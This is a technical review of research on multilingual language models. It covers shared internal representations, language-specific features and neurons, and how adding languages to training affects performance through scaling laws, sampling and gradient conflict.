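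The researchers also trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German. The features that changed most were in the last layers, so poor performance in a language may result partly from difficulty in turning shared meaning into that language's words. Arabic had another disadvantage because the vocabulary often split its words into small pieces, which the first layers had to put back together.

Grammar seems to be partly shared too. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that models represent grammatical concepts with feature directions common to many languages. This supports earlier findings of shared grammar in multilingual BERT and XGLM, which came from studying single entries of the vectors passed between layers. But in the models that Harrasse and colleagues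 trained, the circuits for choosing determiners, such as "the", were largely language-specific, perhaps because languages have different rules for choosing them.

### Removing features for one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that respond to one language in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, and scored each feature by a simple difference:

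ν = average value in the target language − average value in the other nine

For most languages, one feature in each layer scored much higher than the rest. But the same feature can rank highly for two languages. For example, a feature that averages 20 in French, 12 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores 18.7 for French and 9.8 for Spanish. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

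Deng and colleagues removed a feature by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along its direction:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing a language's top two features raised the loss much more in that language than in the others, although the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. Removing the top two French features also affected Spanish in some layers, but hardly affected Japanese.

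In some layers, removing the two French features together did more harm to the model's French than the total from removing each separately. The same happened with two groups of language-selective neurons in Llama 3.1.

This ablation removes everything along the direction d, including contributions from other features that partly point the same way. The score is also higher for features with large average differences between languages, so the directions of high-scoring features may overlap substantially with the language offsets. Removing such a direction would then be much like removing part of an offset.

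The features respond to the preceding text as well as to the spelling of words. Deng and colleagues compared French and Korean nouns by themselves with the same nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish context made the Spanish features more active on these nouns and the features for the noun's own language less active. The change was larger for French than for Korean, and larger in deeper layers. Martins and Dunn similarly found that a preceding sentence moves the vectors of identical words towards that sentence's language.

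Deng and colleagues then used the features to decide which tokens to steer. They added the average difference between two languages to the residual stream only on tokens where the source language's top two features were active. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, this changed the output language more often than adding the difference to every token. In Llama, the success rate rose from 85.7% to 97.0% for Spanish but fell from 88.4% to 78.0% for Thai. The selective method steered three layers and the ordinary method steered one, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the features.

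### Neurons that move sentences into and out of the shared space

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that carry out the conversion. They propose that some neurons move a sentence's vector from its own language's region towards a shared one, and others move it back before the model writes. I.e. the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream should bring it closer to the centre of the target region:

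score = average over sentences of [cos(h + zw, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block, z is the neuron's value, w is its output vector and C is the target centre. For neurons that move sentences inwards, C is the midpoint between the average vectors for English and the other language. For neurons that move them outwards, C is the other language's average vector.

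In Llama 3 8B, researchers searched layers 1 to 20 for inward neurons and layers 21 to 32 for outward ones, and kept the 1,000 with the highest scores for each language. Setting the inward neurons to zero sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and unrelated sentences, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

They then tested the model on factual questions, using only those on which it had originally scored above 0.5. The score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference:

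| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The inward neurons clearly matter, even though they make up only 0.2% of the total. But the differences between languages fit the hypothesis poorly. Japanese and Korean start much further from English than Dutch and Italian do, so they should depend most on neurons that move them towards it, yet their scores fell least. Tezuka and Inoue also found that translations into Dutch and Italian stayed easier to distinguish from unrelated sentences after the ablation, and suggest that these languages are already close to the shared region. If so, it is unclear why the Dutch and Italian scores collapsed.

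The inward neurons may do something more general than convert between languages. About 860 of the 1,000 found for Dutch were also on the Italian list, and about 560 were on the Japanese one, whereas chance would produce an overlap of three or four. All the vectors in a layer share a large component, and a neuron that adds to this component would bring almost any sentence closer to the target centre. Removing such neurons could damage the model generally rather than specifically prevent conversion. Testing the effect of their removal on English questions would help distinguish these possibilities, since English should need little conversion.

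The outward neurons are more language-specific than the inward ones. Tezuka and Inoue measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each group's activations depended on whether a sentence was in the target language. For the 100 highest-scoring outward neurons, this measure ranged from 0.19 for Italian to 0.40 for Japanese. For the inward neurons, it was 0.16 for Japanese and at most 0.05 for the other three languages. Most outward neurons were in the final layer.

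They conclude that some of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies probably help move sentences out of the shared region. This is plausible and would help explain why language-specific neurons are common near the output and why activating them can change the language of an answer. It also suggests that activity-based methods such as LAPE miss most of the neurons that help move sentences into the shared region, because several languages use the same ones.

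### Where features and neurons disagree

Deng and colleagues found that one or two features per layer capture much of what distinguishes a language, whereas neuron studies often list hundreds of neurons per language. These results are compatible, because a feature in the residual stream can represent the combined output of many neurons. If 500 neurons each add 0.02 along a direction that represents French, the total is 10, and removing one neuron reduces it by only 0.2%.

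The disagreement about layers arises partly because the studies examined different parts of the model. Deng and colleagues applied autoencoders to the residual stream, which carries language information through every layer. Transcoder features represent what the feed-forward blocks compute, and in the middle layers these features are mostly shared across languages. A model can therefore have a clear French feature in a middle layer's residual stream even if that layer's feed-forward block does nothing specific to French.

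The early layers are harder to explain. Transcoders have many language-specific features there, but LAPE identifies few language-specific neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1. Harrasse and colleagues note that early features often correspond to single tokens. A neuron that responds to tokens from several languages would not look language-specific, even if a transcoder could separate its responses into language-specific features.

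In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found support for this explanation. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they checked whether the feature or neuron that best identified the phrase was also most active on it. This was true for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features but almost none with neurons. Neurons therefore seem poorly suited to representing such specific text patterns.

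In late layers, many transcoder features are almost the same as neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders, comparing the directions that each feature reads from and writes to with those of individual neurons. Features that closely matched a neuron accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers, but very little in the early layers of the models they examined in most detail. Most language-selective neurons are also in late layers, so many late language features may be those same neurons. Researchers could test this by comparing the language features with the language-selective neurons.

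In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, even features that closely matched neurons were active about a third as often as those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's highest values were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its lower values were more mixed. LAPE counts every positive gate value equally, so it can include weak activity unrelated to language.

Neurons may also be a suitable unit for tracing circuits, although Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders produced more complete and interpretable graphs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct singular or plural verb with about 200 neurons, while holding the other feed-forward neurons at their averages. Circuits made from autoencoder features were no smaller. Shabalin and Piotrowski found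 that a small set of active neurons, after a simple learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders reconstructed the feed-forward outputs more accurately.

Transcoder features can also change when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the features matching neurons recur reliably, but their results are less clear for large transcoders. With 32,000 features, about 78% of those that recurred matched a neuron, compared with only 48% with a million features. Researchers also choose the number of features, so counting French features would not show how much of a model's capacity French uses.

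## Training on more languages: how large the loss is

Researchers train models on different sets of languages and compare them to find out, for example, how much worse a model's French becomes when it also learns Thai. Some have found severe losses and others almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

### From 7 languages to 100

Conneau and colleagues trained encoders of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They tested the models on natural language inference (XNLI), with training examples in English and test questions in other languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages (those with little training text), such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% for the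 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language one.

Larger models recovered some of the loss. When Conneau and colleagues widened the model's internal vectors from 768 entries to 960, a 30-language model matched the 7-language one. A 100-language model with 1,152 entries still lagged behind. They attribute this to the vocabulary, which had 150,000 tokens in every model, so each language got fewer as the number of languages grew. In another test with 100 languages, XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8% when they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and shrank the rest of the model to keep the total parameter count constant. Some of the loss may therefore come from splitting words into small pieces rather than from a shortage of neurons.

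They also had to decide how often the model should see each language. If they had sampled languages in proportion to their text, the model would have seen very little Swahili. They instead raised each language's number of sentences, n, to a power α:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

With α = 0.3, the value they chose, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another appears only about 8 times as often. Higher values improved results for English and French but worsened them for Swahili and Urdu, so developers can partly choose which languages the loss affects.

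The fall of 4.1 points is measured against the seven-language model, so it does not show how either model compares with one trained on a single language. The final version of XLM-R, which has 550 million parameters and was trained on 100 languages, was competitive with the English-only encoder RoBERTa on English tests.

### Adding languages without removing text

As Conneau and colleagues added languages, each one's share of the training shrank, so a model might be worse at French because it had seen less French. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, avoided this problem by keeping the text in one target language constant while adding text in ten others. They trained 1,989 monolingual models and 8,454 multilingual ones, covering 252 target languages. The largest had about 46 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as XLM-R. Each target language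 kept its own tokeniser, so adding languages could not break its words into smaller pieces.

The researchers converted each result into the amount of target-language text that a monolingual model of the same size would need to perform equally well. For languages with only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped the largest models as much as 33% more target-language text would have. The same amount of text from dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more. Adding a billion tokens from similar languages was also equivalent to 22% more, so the benefit peaked below a billion tokens.

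Performance got worse on high-resource languages, which had a billion tokens each. Adding another billion tokens in other languages hurt performance about as much as removing 63% of the target language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, the opposite of their effect on low-resource languages.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the models were running out of capacity, partly because the smallest models lost the most. This is plausible, but they measure the damage as an equivalent loss of training text, which probably exaggerates the difference between small and larger models. More text hardly improves a very small model that already has plenty, so even a slight rise in its loss is equivalent to losing most of its text. The same rise in a larger model would be equivalent to losing less.

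The experiments always added ten languages, so they measure the effect of adding more text in other languages. They do not show whether a billion tokens spread over fifty languages would do more harm than a billion spread over ten.

### A scaling law for the number of languages

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) varied the number of languages in much larger models. Their 774 training runs covered over 400 languages and models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the experiments on the curse of multilinguality, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language. The baseline was a monolingual model of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text. Loss rose as they added languages, but less so in larger models.

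They summarised these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

L = L₀ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text in that language alone. L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little text. The researchers estimated A, B and the exponents from their training runs. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the standard scaling law for a model trained on one language.

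The exponents φ and ψ describe what happens when K grows. φ is 0.11, so every added language slightly worsens the shortage of parameters. ψ is −0.04, so added languages slightly reduce the amount of text needed in each language, which is evidence of cross-lingual transfer.

Suppose a developer wants to cover r times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The cheapest way is to restore each term to its original size:

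- parameters: multiply by r^(φ/α)
- total text: multiply by r^(1 + ψ/β)

Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model trained on four times as many languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Each language then has 2.74/4 = 0.685 times as much text as before, or 32% less. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives figures of 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text for twice as many languages.

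Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by total text, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute. A single model therefore saves little compute, but it needs only 1.4 times the original number of parameters, compared with 4 times for the four models combined. If each language needed its own parameters, the single model would also need 4 times as many, so by this measure languages share most of the capacity they use.

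The law also shows how much depends on which quantity researchers hold constant. The worked example implies that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. If the number of languages quadruples and the model stays the same size, the two terms change as follows:

| | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text |
|---|---|---|
| Same text per language | +16% | −5% |
| Same total text | +16% | +16% |

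When model size and the amount of training text are balanced as efficiently as possible, the first kind of loss is about a third as large as the second. If the text per language stays the same as languages are added, the two changes almost exactly cancel, so there is essentially no curse. If the total text stays the same, the avoidable loss (everything except L₀) rises by 16%.

This also helps explain the opposite effects that Chang and colleagues found. When a model has only a million tokens of the target language, the main problem is too little text, so transfer from other languages helps. In a small model with a billion tokens of the target language, the shortage of parameters matters more, and adding languages makes that shortage worse.

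These calculations are rough. Both exponents are small, so modest errors in them could turn a slight loss into a slight gain. The law also assumes that every language has an equal share of the text, and it does not account for repeating the same text, which is often necessary for low-resource languages. The law is based on mixtures of at most 50 languages, and the 400 languages appear only in other parts of the study.

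### Which languages help each other

The law treats all languages as interchangeable, but French presumably affects Spanish differently from the way Thai does. Longpre and colleagues therefore measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, then trained a bilingual model on equal amounts of that language and another until it reached the same loss:

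score = 2 − (total tokens for the bilingual model / tokens for the monolingual model)

If the other language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means interference.

The full matrix covers 38 languages, but the researchers measured scores directly only for pairs among ten of them. They estimated the other scores by training a multilingual model further on one language and testing it on the rest. For pairs with known scores, these estimates explained 85% of the variation.

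English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every partner. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it gained in return, although the effects were more symmetrical between languages that shared a script and family. Languages interfered with one another less in larger models.

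Sharing a script made the largest difference. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a bilingual model needs about 12% more text in the target language than a monolingual one if the scripts match, and 20% more if they differ. So even languages that share a script interfere with each other on average.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps mainly because it lets languages share tokens. LAPE's sensitivity to script fits this explanation. But for low-resource languages, Chang and colleagues found that similarity in grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in their models' performance, and that adding vocabulary overlap and geographical distance raised this only to 26.4%. Script also tends to correlate with language family and with the quality of the available text, so the difference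 between −0.23 and −0.39 may not be entirely due to script.

Language families are a less reliable guide. The scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) grouped 23 languages into five families. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) criticises it for assuming that transfer happens only within a family. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found evidence against that assumption in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models on Slavic languages plus a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally when they made up half of the text or less. Russian was slightly better above that share, and combining the two was best.

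*Interference Matrix* (2025) directly measured interference between every pair of 83 languages, but in encoders with only two layers. Foroutan and colleagues cite it as evidence that interference depends more on script than on language family, a finding that agrees with the matrix from Longpre and colleagues.

### Up to 400 languages with little loss

Foroutan and colleagues also challenge the idea that adding languages necessarily makes a model worse. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion in English. The other 60 billion came from the 25 to 400 most common other languages in FineWeb2, a collection of web pages. They divided these tokens among the languages either in proportion to the available text (natural sampling) or with a formula that gives rare languages a larger share (temperature sampling). Their temperature of 3.3 is almost exactly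 equivalent to the α = 0.3 that Conneau and colleagues used.

The table shows the results for English:

| Other languages | Loss, natural | Loss, temperature | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With natural sampling, adding 375 languages did not change English loss. With temperature sampling, loss rose by 0.03 in English and by up to about 0.1 in the other languages, which multiplies perplexity by 1.1. The rise was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in the existing languages constant as they added new ones.

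Foroutan and colleagues attribute the better English results under natural sampling to the larger amounts of German, French and similar languages. That does not explain why accuracy with 25 languages differs by seven points while the loss is almost the same. Accuracy may therefore depend on something other than how well the models predict English.

In a separate experiment with 30 languages and 1.1-billion-parameter models, the researchers varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so that English replaced text in the other languages, loss in those languages was stable until English reached about 40% of the text and then rose. When they kept all 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English to them, English could make up 60% of the total without harming the other languages.

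The order in which a model sees languages mattered little. Foroutan and colleagues compared training on all languages from the start with three schedules that added languages in stages. One began with English, another with four major languages including English, and the third with English followed by the other three. Adding new languages temporarily lowered performance in the earlier ones. Average loss in the languages outside these four was about the same under every schedule. English did better under some schedules, but mainly because they included more English. In *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), a study with English, Dutch and Chinese, mixing the languages throughout worked better than introducing them in stages, particularly when one language dominated the data. That study trained only one model for each setting.

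Foroutan and colleagues suggest that temperature sampling does harm because text in rare languages is often of poor quality, but they did not test this by cleaning the text. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI did clean its text, and trained 3-billion-parameter models on half English and half one other language. Improving only the English half raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, with an average gain of 3.9%. The company, which has a commercial interest in the result, concludes that the curse results from correctable problems with data. Better text did help, but every model was trained on two languages and there was no monolingual baseline, so the experiment did not test whether better text would stop performance from falling as languages are added.

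### Correcting spelling in 12 languages

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found a much larger loss in a much smaller model. The task was to turn informal spellings into standard ones, such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The model had only 1.49 million parameters and no previous training. Rahbar trained it on random sets of 1 to 12 languages, for a total of 390 runs, and scored it by how much it improved on leaving every word unchanged:

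error reduction = (accuracy − accuracy of copying) / (1 − accuracy of copying)

Two of the twelve languages, Spanish and Italian, had so few misspelled words to learn from that the model always introduced more errors than it corrected in them. For the other ten, the average score was 0.312 when training on one language, peaked at 0.316 with two and fell to 0.191 with twelve. Rahbar reports this drop from the peak as a 40% fall in "accuracy". Including Spanish and Italian makes it 45%. Ordinary accuracy changes much less. If 10% of words need correcting, the drop for the ten languages lowers the share of correct words from 93.2% to 91.9%.

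Rahbar then capped the total training text, so that a twelve-language model had no more than a one-language model. The score fell by 52%. Rahbar argues that this rules out the amount of data as an explanation and suggests that languages compete for capacity in a model of fixed size. But under the cap, each language has less text as languages are added, so we would expect a steeper fall even without competition.

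The original experiment is better evidence of competition, because it used all of each language's text. But training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, which is enough to go through the English text 58 times but the text of all twelve languages only seven times. The twelve-language model may have been worse at English partly because it was trained less on English. Rahbar acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate the effect of limited training from that of limited parameters or interference.

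### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments on the number of languages or the amount of text in other languages.

| Study | Languages | Largest model (parameters) | Baseline | Text in each language as others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 7–100 | 550 million, for the final model only | 7-language model | Smaller share of training |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 or 11 | 46 million | Monolingual model | Constant for the target language |
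| Longpre and colleagues | 1–50 | 8 billion | Monolingual model with the same total text | Falls |
| Foroutan and colleagues | 26–401, including English | 3 billion | Model with English and 25 others | Constant for English; falls for others, except in one set of runs |
| Rahbar | 1–12 | 1.49 million | One-language model | Constant, or falls under the cap |

Comparisons that start from a multilingual baseline can miss part of the loss. According to the scaling law from Longpre and colleagues, going from 1 to 25 evenly sampled languages increases the loss from too few parameters by 42%. Foroutan and colleagues start with 25 languages besides English, so their comparison doesn't include this increase. They found that 400 languages are about as good as 25, but both models could still be worse than a monolingual one.

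Sampling determines how many languages a model effectively has to learn. *ÜberWeb* counts about 1,005 billion tokens of Russian in FineWeb2 and 39 billion of Bengali. Natural sampling would show a model 26 times as much Russian as Bengali, while a temperature of 3.3 reduces this to 2.7 times. The languages that Foroutan and colleagues added last are the rarest, so under natural sampling they take up little of the training. A model trained on 400 languages in these proportions is much closer to one trained on 25 than one might expect from the number of languages. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new language displaced as much text as possible.

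The measured damage also depends on which languages researchers score. In Rahbar's experiments, training on all twelve languages instead of one cut the English score by 77% and the Serbian score by only 3%. In the temperature-sampled models of Foroutan and colleagues, loss rose about three times as much in some other languages as in English, which kept all its text. Averages over the original languages also leave out the benefit to the added languages. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that the damage also varied across eight set-ups with different computing budgets, sampling methods and scored languages.

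These differences leave one disagreement unexplained. Chang and colleagues found that adding text in other languages hurt high-resource languages even when those languages kept all their own text, whereas Foroutan and colleagues added 135 billion tokens of English without harming the other languages. The amount of text does not explain this, since it was about 230 tokens per parameter in Chang and colleagues' smallest models and 205 in Foroutan and colleagues' models. Foroutan and colleagues' larger models may be better at sharing what they learn across languages, as the reduced interference in larger bilingual models suggests. The number of languages may also matter, because Chang and colleagues added ten languages to models that had one, while Foroutan and colleagues added one to models that already had many. Repeating Chang and colleagues' experiment with billion-parameter models would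 show how much of the difference is due to size.

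## Whether competition for capacity explains the loss

The usual explanation for the curse of multilinguality is that languages compete for capacity, meaning a model's fixed number of parameters. This is a claim about the best that a model of a given size could do. If it is right, no choice of weights would let the model handle 100 languages as well as it could handle ten. But a model could also get worse for other reasons:

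- It may train less on each language, if the total amount of training stays the same.
- Its languages may pull the weights in different directions. Each batch of text produces a gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. If the gradients for French and Thai conflict, the updates partly cancel, and training may never reach good weights even if they exist.
- Its languages have to share a vocabulary, so more of their words may reach the model in pieces.

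Researchers often call several of these "capacity", as Rahbar does, but different evidence would single out each cause:

| Cause of the loss | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Too few parameters | No training method removes the loss, but a larger model does |
| Less training per language | The loss disappears if each language keeps its text and its number of updates |
| Conflicting gradients | A better training method removes the loss without extra parameters |
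| Shared vocabulary | The loss disappears if each language's words stay in the same pieces |

A shortage of parameters is the hardest explanation to establish, because researchers can't try every training method. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models lose less, but this doesn't prove a shortage, since extra parameters may also reduce conflict between gradients.

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, tested two of the other causes. They trained encoders on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, always with the same tokeniser. In one set of runs, every model trained for 125,000 steps, so each language got less training as others joined. In another, they trained models with more languages for longer, up to 269,000 steps, so that the original 13 languages always had the same number of examples. Performance fell in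 both sets as languages were added. Chang and colleagues found a similar drop for high-resource languages, which kept all their text and their own tokeniser. Less training and a shared vocabulary therefore can't explain the whole loss, but these experiments do not separate a shortage of parameters from conflicting gradients.

### How many dimensions languages need

In August 2026, Bafna and colleagues published a theorem about one kind of capacity, the number of dimensions in a model's internal vectors. They start from an ideal space in which every concept has one vector. A multilingual space has a vector for each concept in each language, and they call it perfectly multilingual if it meets two conditions:

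- Monolingual structure: within each language, the similarities between concepts have the same order as in the ideal space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then German "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "Bellen".
- Cross-lingual alignment: a concept's vector in one language is closer to its vector in any other language than to any different concept's vector in any language. "Dog" must be closer to "Hund" than to "cat".

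Giving all translations the same vector would trivially meet both conditions. Bafna and colleagues therefore also require a minimum separation between any two vectors, and this minimum does not depend on the number of languages.

Their construction uses the split between meaning and language offset, but gives the offset dimensions of its own. In the simplest version, the concept vector z and the language offset u both have length 1, and the full vector places one after the other:

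x = (z, u) / √2

The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the average of two cosines, one for the concepts and one for the languages:

cos(x₁, x₂) = (cos(z₁, z₂) + cos(u₁, u₂)) / 2

Within a language, the second cosine is always 1, so every similarity is (cos(z₁, z₂) + 1)/2. This preserves the order of the ideal space, so the first condition holds. For the second condition, if different concepts always have a cosine below 0.9, "dog" and "cat" have a similarity below (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. "Dog" and "Hund" share a concept, so their similarity is (1 + cos(u₁, u₂))/2, which is above 0.95 if the English and German offsets have a cosine above 0.9. The offsets must therefore be close together, but Bafna and colleagues also require their cosines to be below 0.99 to keep them distinct.

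The number of offsets that fit between these limits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each offset is a point on a sphere, and no other offset may come within about eight degrees of it. With every added dimension, a patch of that size covers a smaller share of the sphere, by a roughly constant factor. The region that has to hold all the offsets shrinks too, but more slowly, so more of them fit. With limits of 0.9 and 0.99, the proof implies growth by a factor of about 1.6 per dimension, so doubling the number of languages would take only about one and a half more dimensions.

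A similar argument shows that the number of dimensions needed must grow at least logarithmically with the number of versions of a concept, however they are arranged. The versions must all be some minimum angle apart, and the number that can be this far apart grows at most exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Logarithmic growth could still be expensive if it started from a large number, so Bafna and colleagues also prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. They use one dimension to give all the offsets a large component in common and choose a random direction for each language in the other 29:

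cos(u₁, u₂) = 0.945 + 0.055 × cos(y₁, y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the random directions. The result lies between 0.9 and 0.99 unless the cosine of y₁ and y₂ is above 9/11 or below −9/11. The probability that a given pair falls outside this range is about 1 in 30 million. There are 24.5 million pairs of languages, so a random choice of directions puts an average of 0.82 pairs outside the range. Since the average is below one, at least one choice of directions must put none outside it.

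For comparison, the smaller models that Conneau and colleagues trained on up to 100 languages had internal vectors with 768 entries. Thirty is 4% of that.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the number of dimensions needed to hold the vectors, not the number of parameters needed to produce them. A model has to learn that "Hund" means dog, that German nouns have three genders, and how to order the words in a German sentence. If a new language needs 10,000 tokens of its own, a model with 768-entry vectors needs about 7.7 million parameters for their rows in the embedding matrix alone, however few dimensions the language's offset needs. The number of parameters needed for such things could grow in proportion to the number of languages, so the theorem does not rule out that languages compete for parameters.

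It also assumes all languages have the same concepts, related in the same ways. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that concepts specific to one language could require more dimensions. They also say their conditions are most relevant to searching for similar texts, and that the middle layers of models that write text may need different conditions.

The construction also allows two languages' vectors for the same concept to have a cosine similarity of (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995, so a model would have to detect very slight differences to write in the right language.

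Finally, the theorem shows that a suitable arrangement exists, but training might not find it. Bafna and colleagues found that their own models did not resemble the construction. In a set-up where performance held up, they estimated how many dimensions the differences between translations' vectors effectively occupied. The figure rose to about 50% of the available dimensions as they added languages. The directions that distinguished languages also overlapped substantially with those that distinguished concepts, whereas the construction keeps them separate. The 50% figure may be too high an estimate of the share that language identity takes up, because translations also differ in wording and emphasis. Even so, real models seem to use their dimensions much less efficiently than they could.

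### When the curse appears

Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer encoders on 10 to 100 languages, adding the languages with the most text first. In their four training regimes, the total amount of text either stayed at 500 million tokens or grew with the number of languages, and the languages had either equal shares or shares that reflected how much text exists in each. They averaged each regime's scores both over all the training languages and over the ten they had started with.

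They used three measures: how well each language's vectors reproduced the neighbourhoods of a strong English model, how well the model predicted missing words, and how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation. They counted a set-up as cursed if all three got worse as they added languages. By this standard, four of the eight were:

| Total text | Shares | All training languages | First ten languages |
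|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | Cursed | Cursed |
| Fixed | Realistic | Cursed | Not cursed |
| Growing | Equal | Not cursed | Not cursed |
| Growing | Realistic | Cursed | Not cursed |

The pattern suggests that the amount of training per language matters most. In three of the four set-ups without a curse, the scored languages kept all their text. In the fourth, with fixed text and realistic shares, the first ten languages lost relatively little text because the later ones were rare. The cursed set-up with growing text and realistic shares may not have harmed existing languages. No language lost text, and the average fell because the added languages had little to learn from.

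These results seem to conflict with those of Pfeiffer and colleagues, whose models got worse even when the original languages kept all their examples. The amount of text may explain the difference. When Bafna and colleagues gave languages equal shares and let the total text grow as they added languages, each language had 50 million tokens. Pfeiffer and colleagues gave their original languages an average of about 20 million text samples each, which must contain many more tokens. The scaling law from Longpre and colleagues suggests that a shortage of parameters may not show when a model is trained on little text in each language.

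### Conflicting gradients

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, looked for conflict between languages during training. They trained small encoders on English and one of Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili or Telugu, and compared them with monolingual encoders. The monolingual encoders did better in every language except Swahili, so adding even one language can reduce performance.

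This comparison can't identify the cause. Every model trained for the same number of steps with a 32,000-token vocabulary, so a bilingual model had less training and fewer vocabulary tokens for each language.

The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for two languages every ten training steps. A negative value means that an update that helps one language tends to harm the other. Gradients for Arabic and English were less similar than those for French and English, and both pairs were less similar than gradients from two batches of English. Early in training, the similarity was negative for both language pairs and positive for the two English batches.

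A shortage of parameters would itself cause gradients to conflict, so the two explanations are not necessarily rivals. Suppose a model has trained on equal amounts of Arabic and English until no small change to its weights can reduce the total loss. The two languages' gradients must then add up to zero. If the model has room for both languages, each gradient can be zero. If it doesn't, the gradients point in opposite directions, because any change that improves one language makes the other worse. We would therefore expect a model that lacks room for both languages to still show conflict at the end of training. Wang and colleagues found the clearest conflict near the beginning, which fits a problem with the training process better than a shortage of parameters.

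Two of their other results are also evidence against a simple shortage of capacity. When they cut the French text from 16.2 million sentences to 100,000, the bilingual model should have had much less French to store, but it did no better in English. Adding a third language also had little effect. Performance in Hindi was almost unchanged when they added Marathi to English and Hindi, as was performance in Telugu when they added Kannada to English and Telugu.

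The researchers then gave each language its own parts of the model. In the table, "same language" means that they trained and tested the model on a task in one language, and "from English" means that they trained it on the task in English and tested it in another language. Adapters are small layers inserted between the model's existing layers. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Model | Finding names, same language | Finding names, from English | Answering questions, same language | Answering questions, from English |
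|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 86.9 | – | 62.0 | – |
| Bilingual, fully shared | 84.7 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 40.1 |
| Private feed-forward blocks | 86.5 | 13.8 | 60.9 | 1.7 |
| Private attention | 84.8 | 16.7 | 59.4 | 1.6 |
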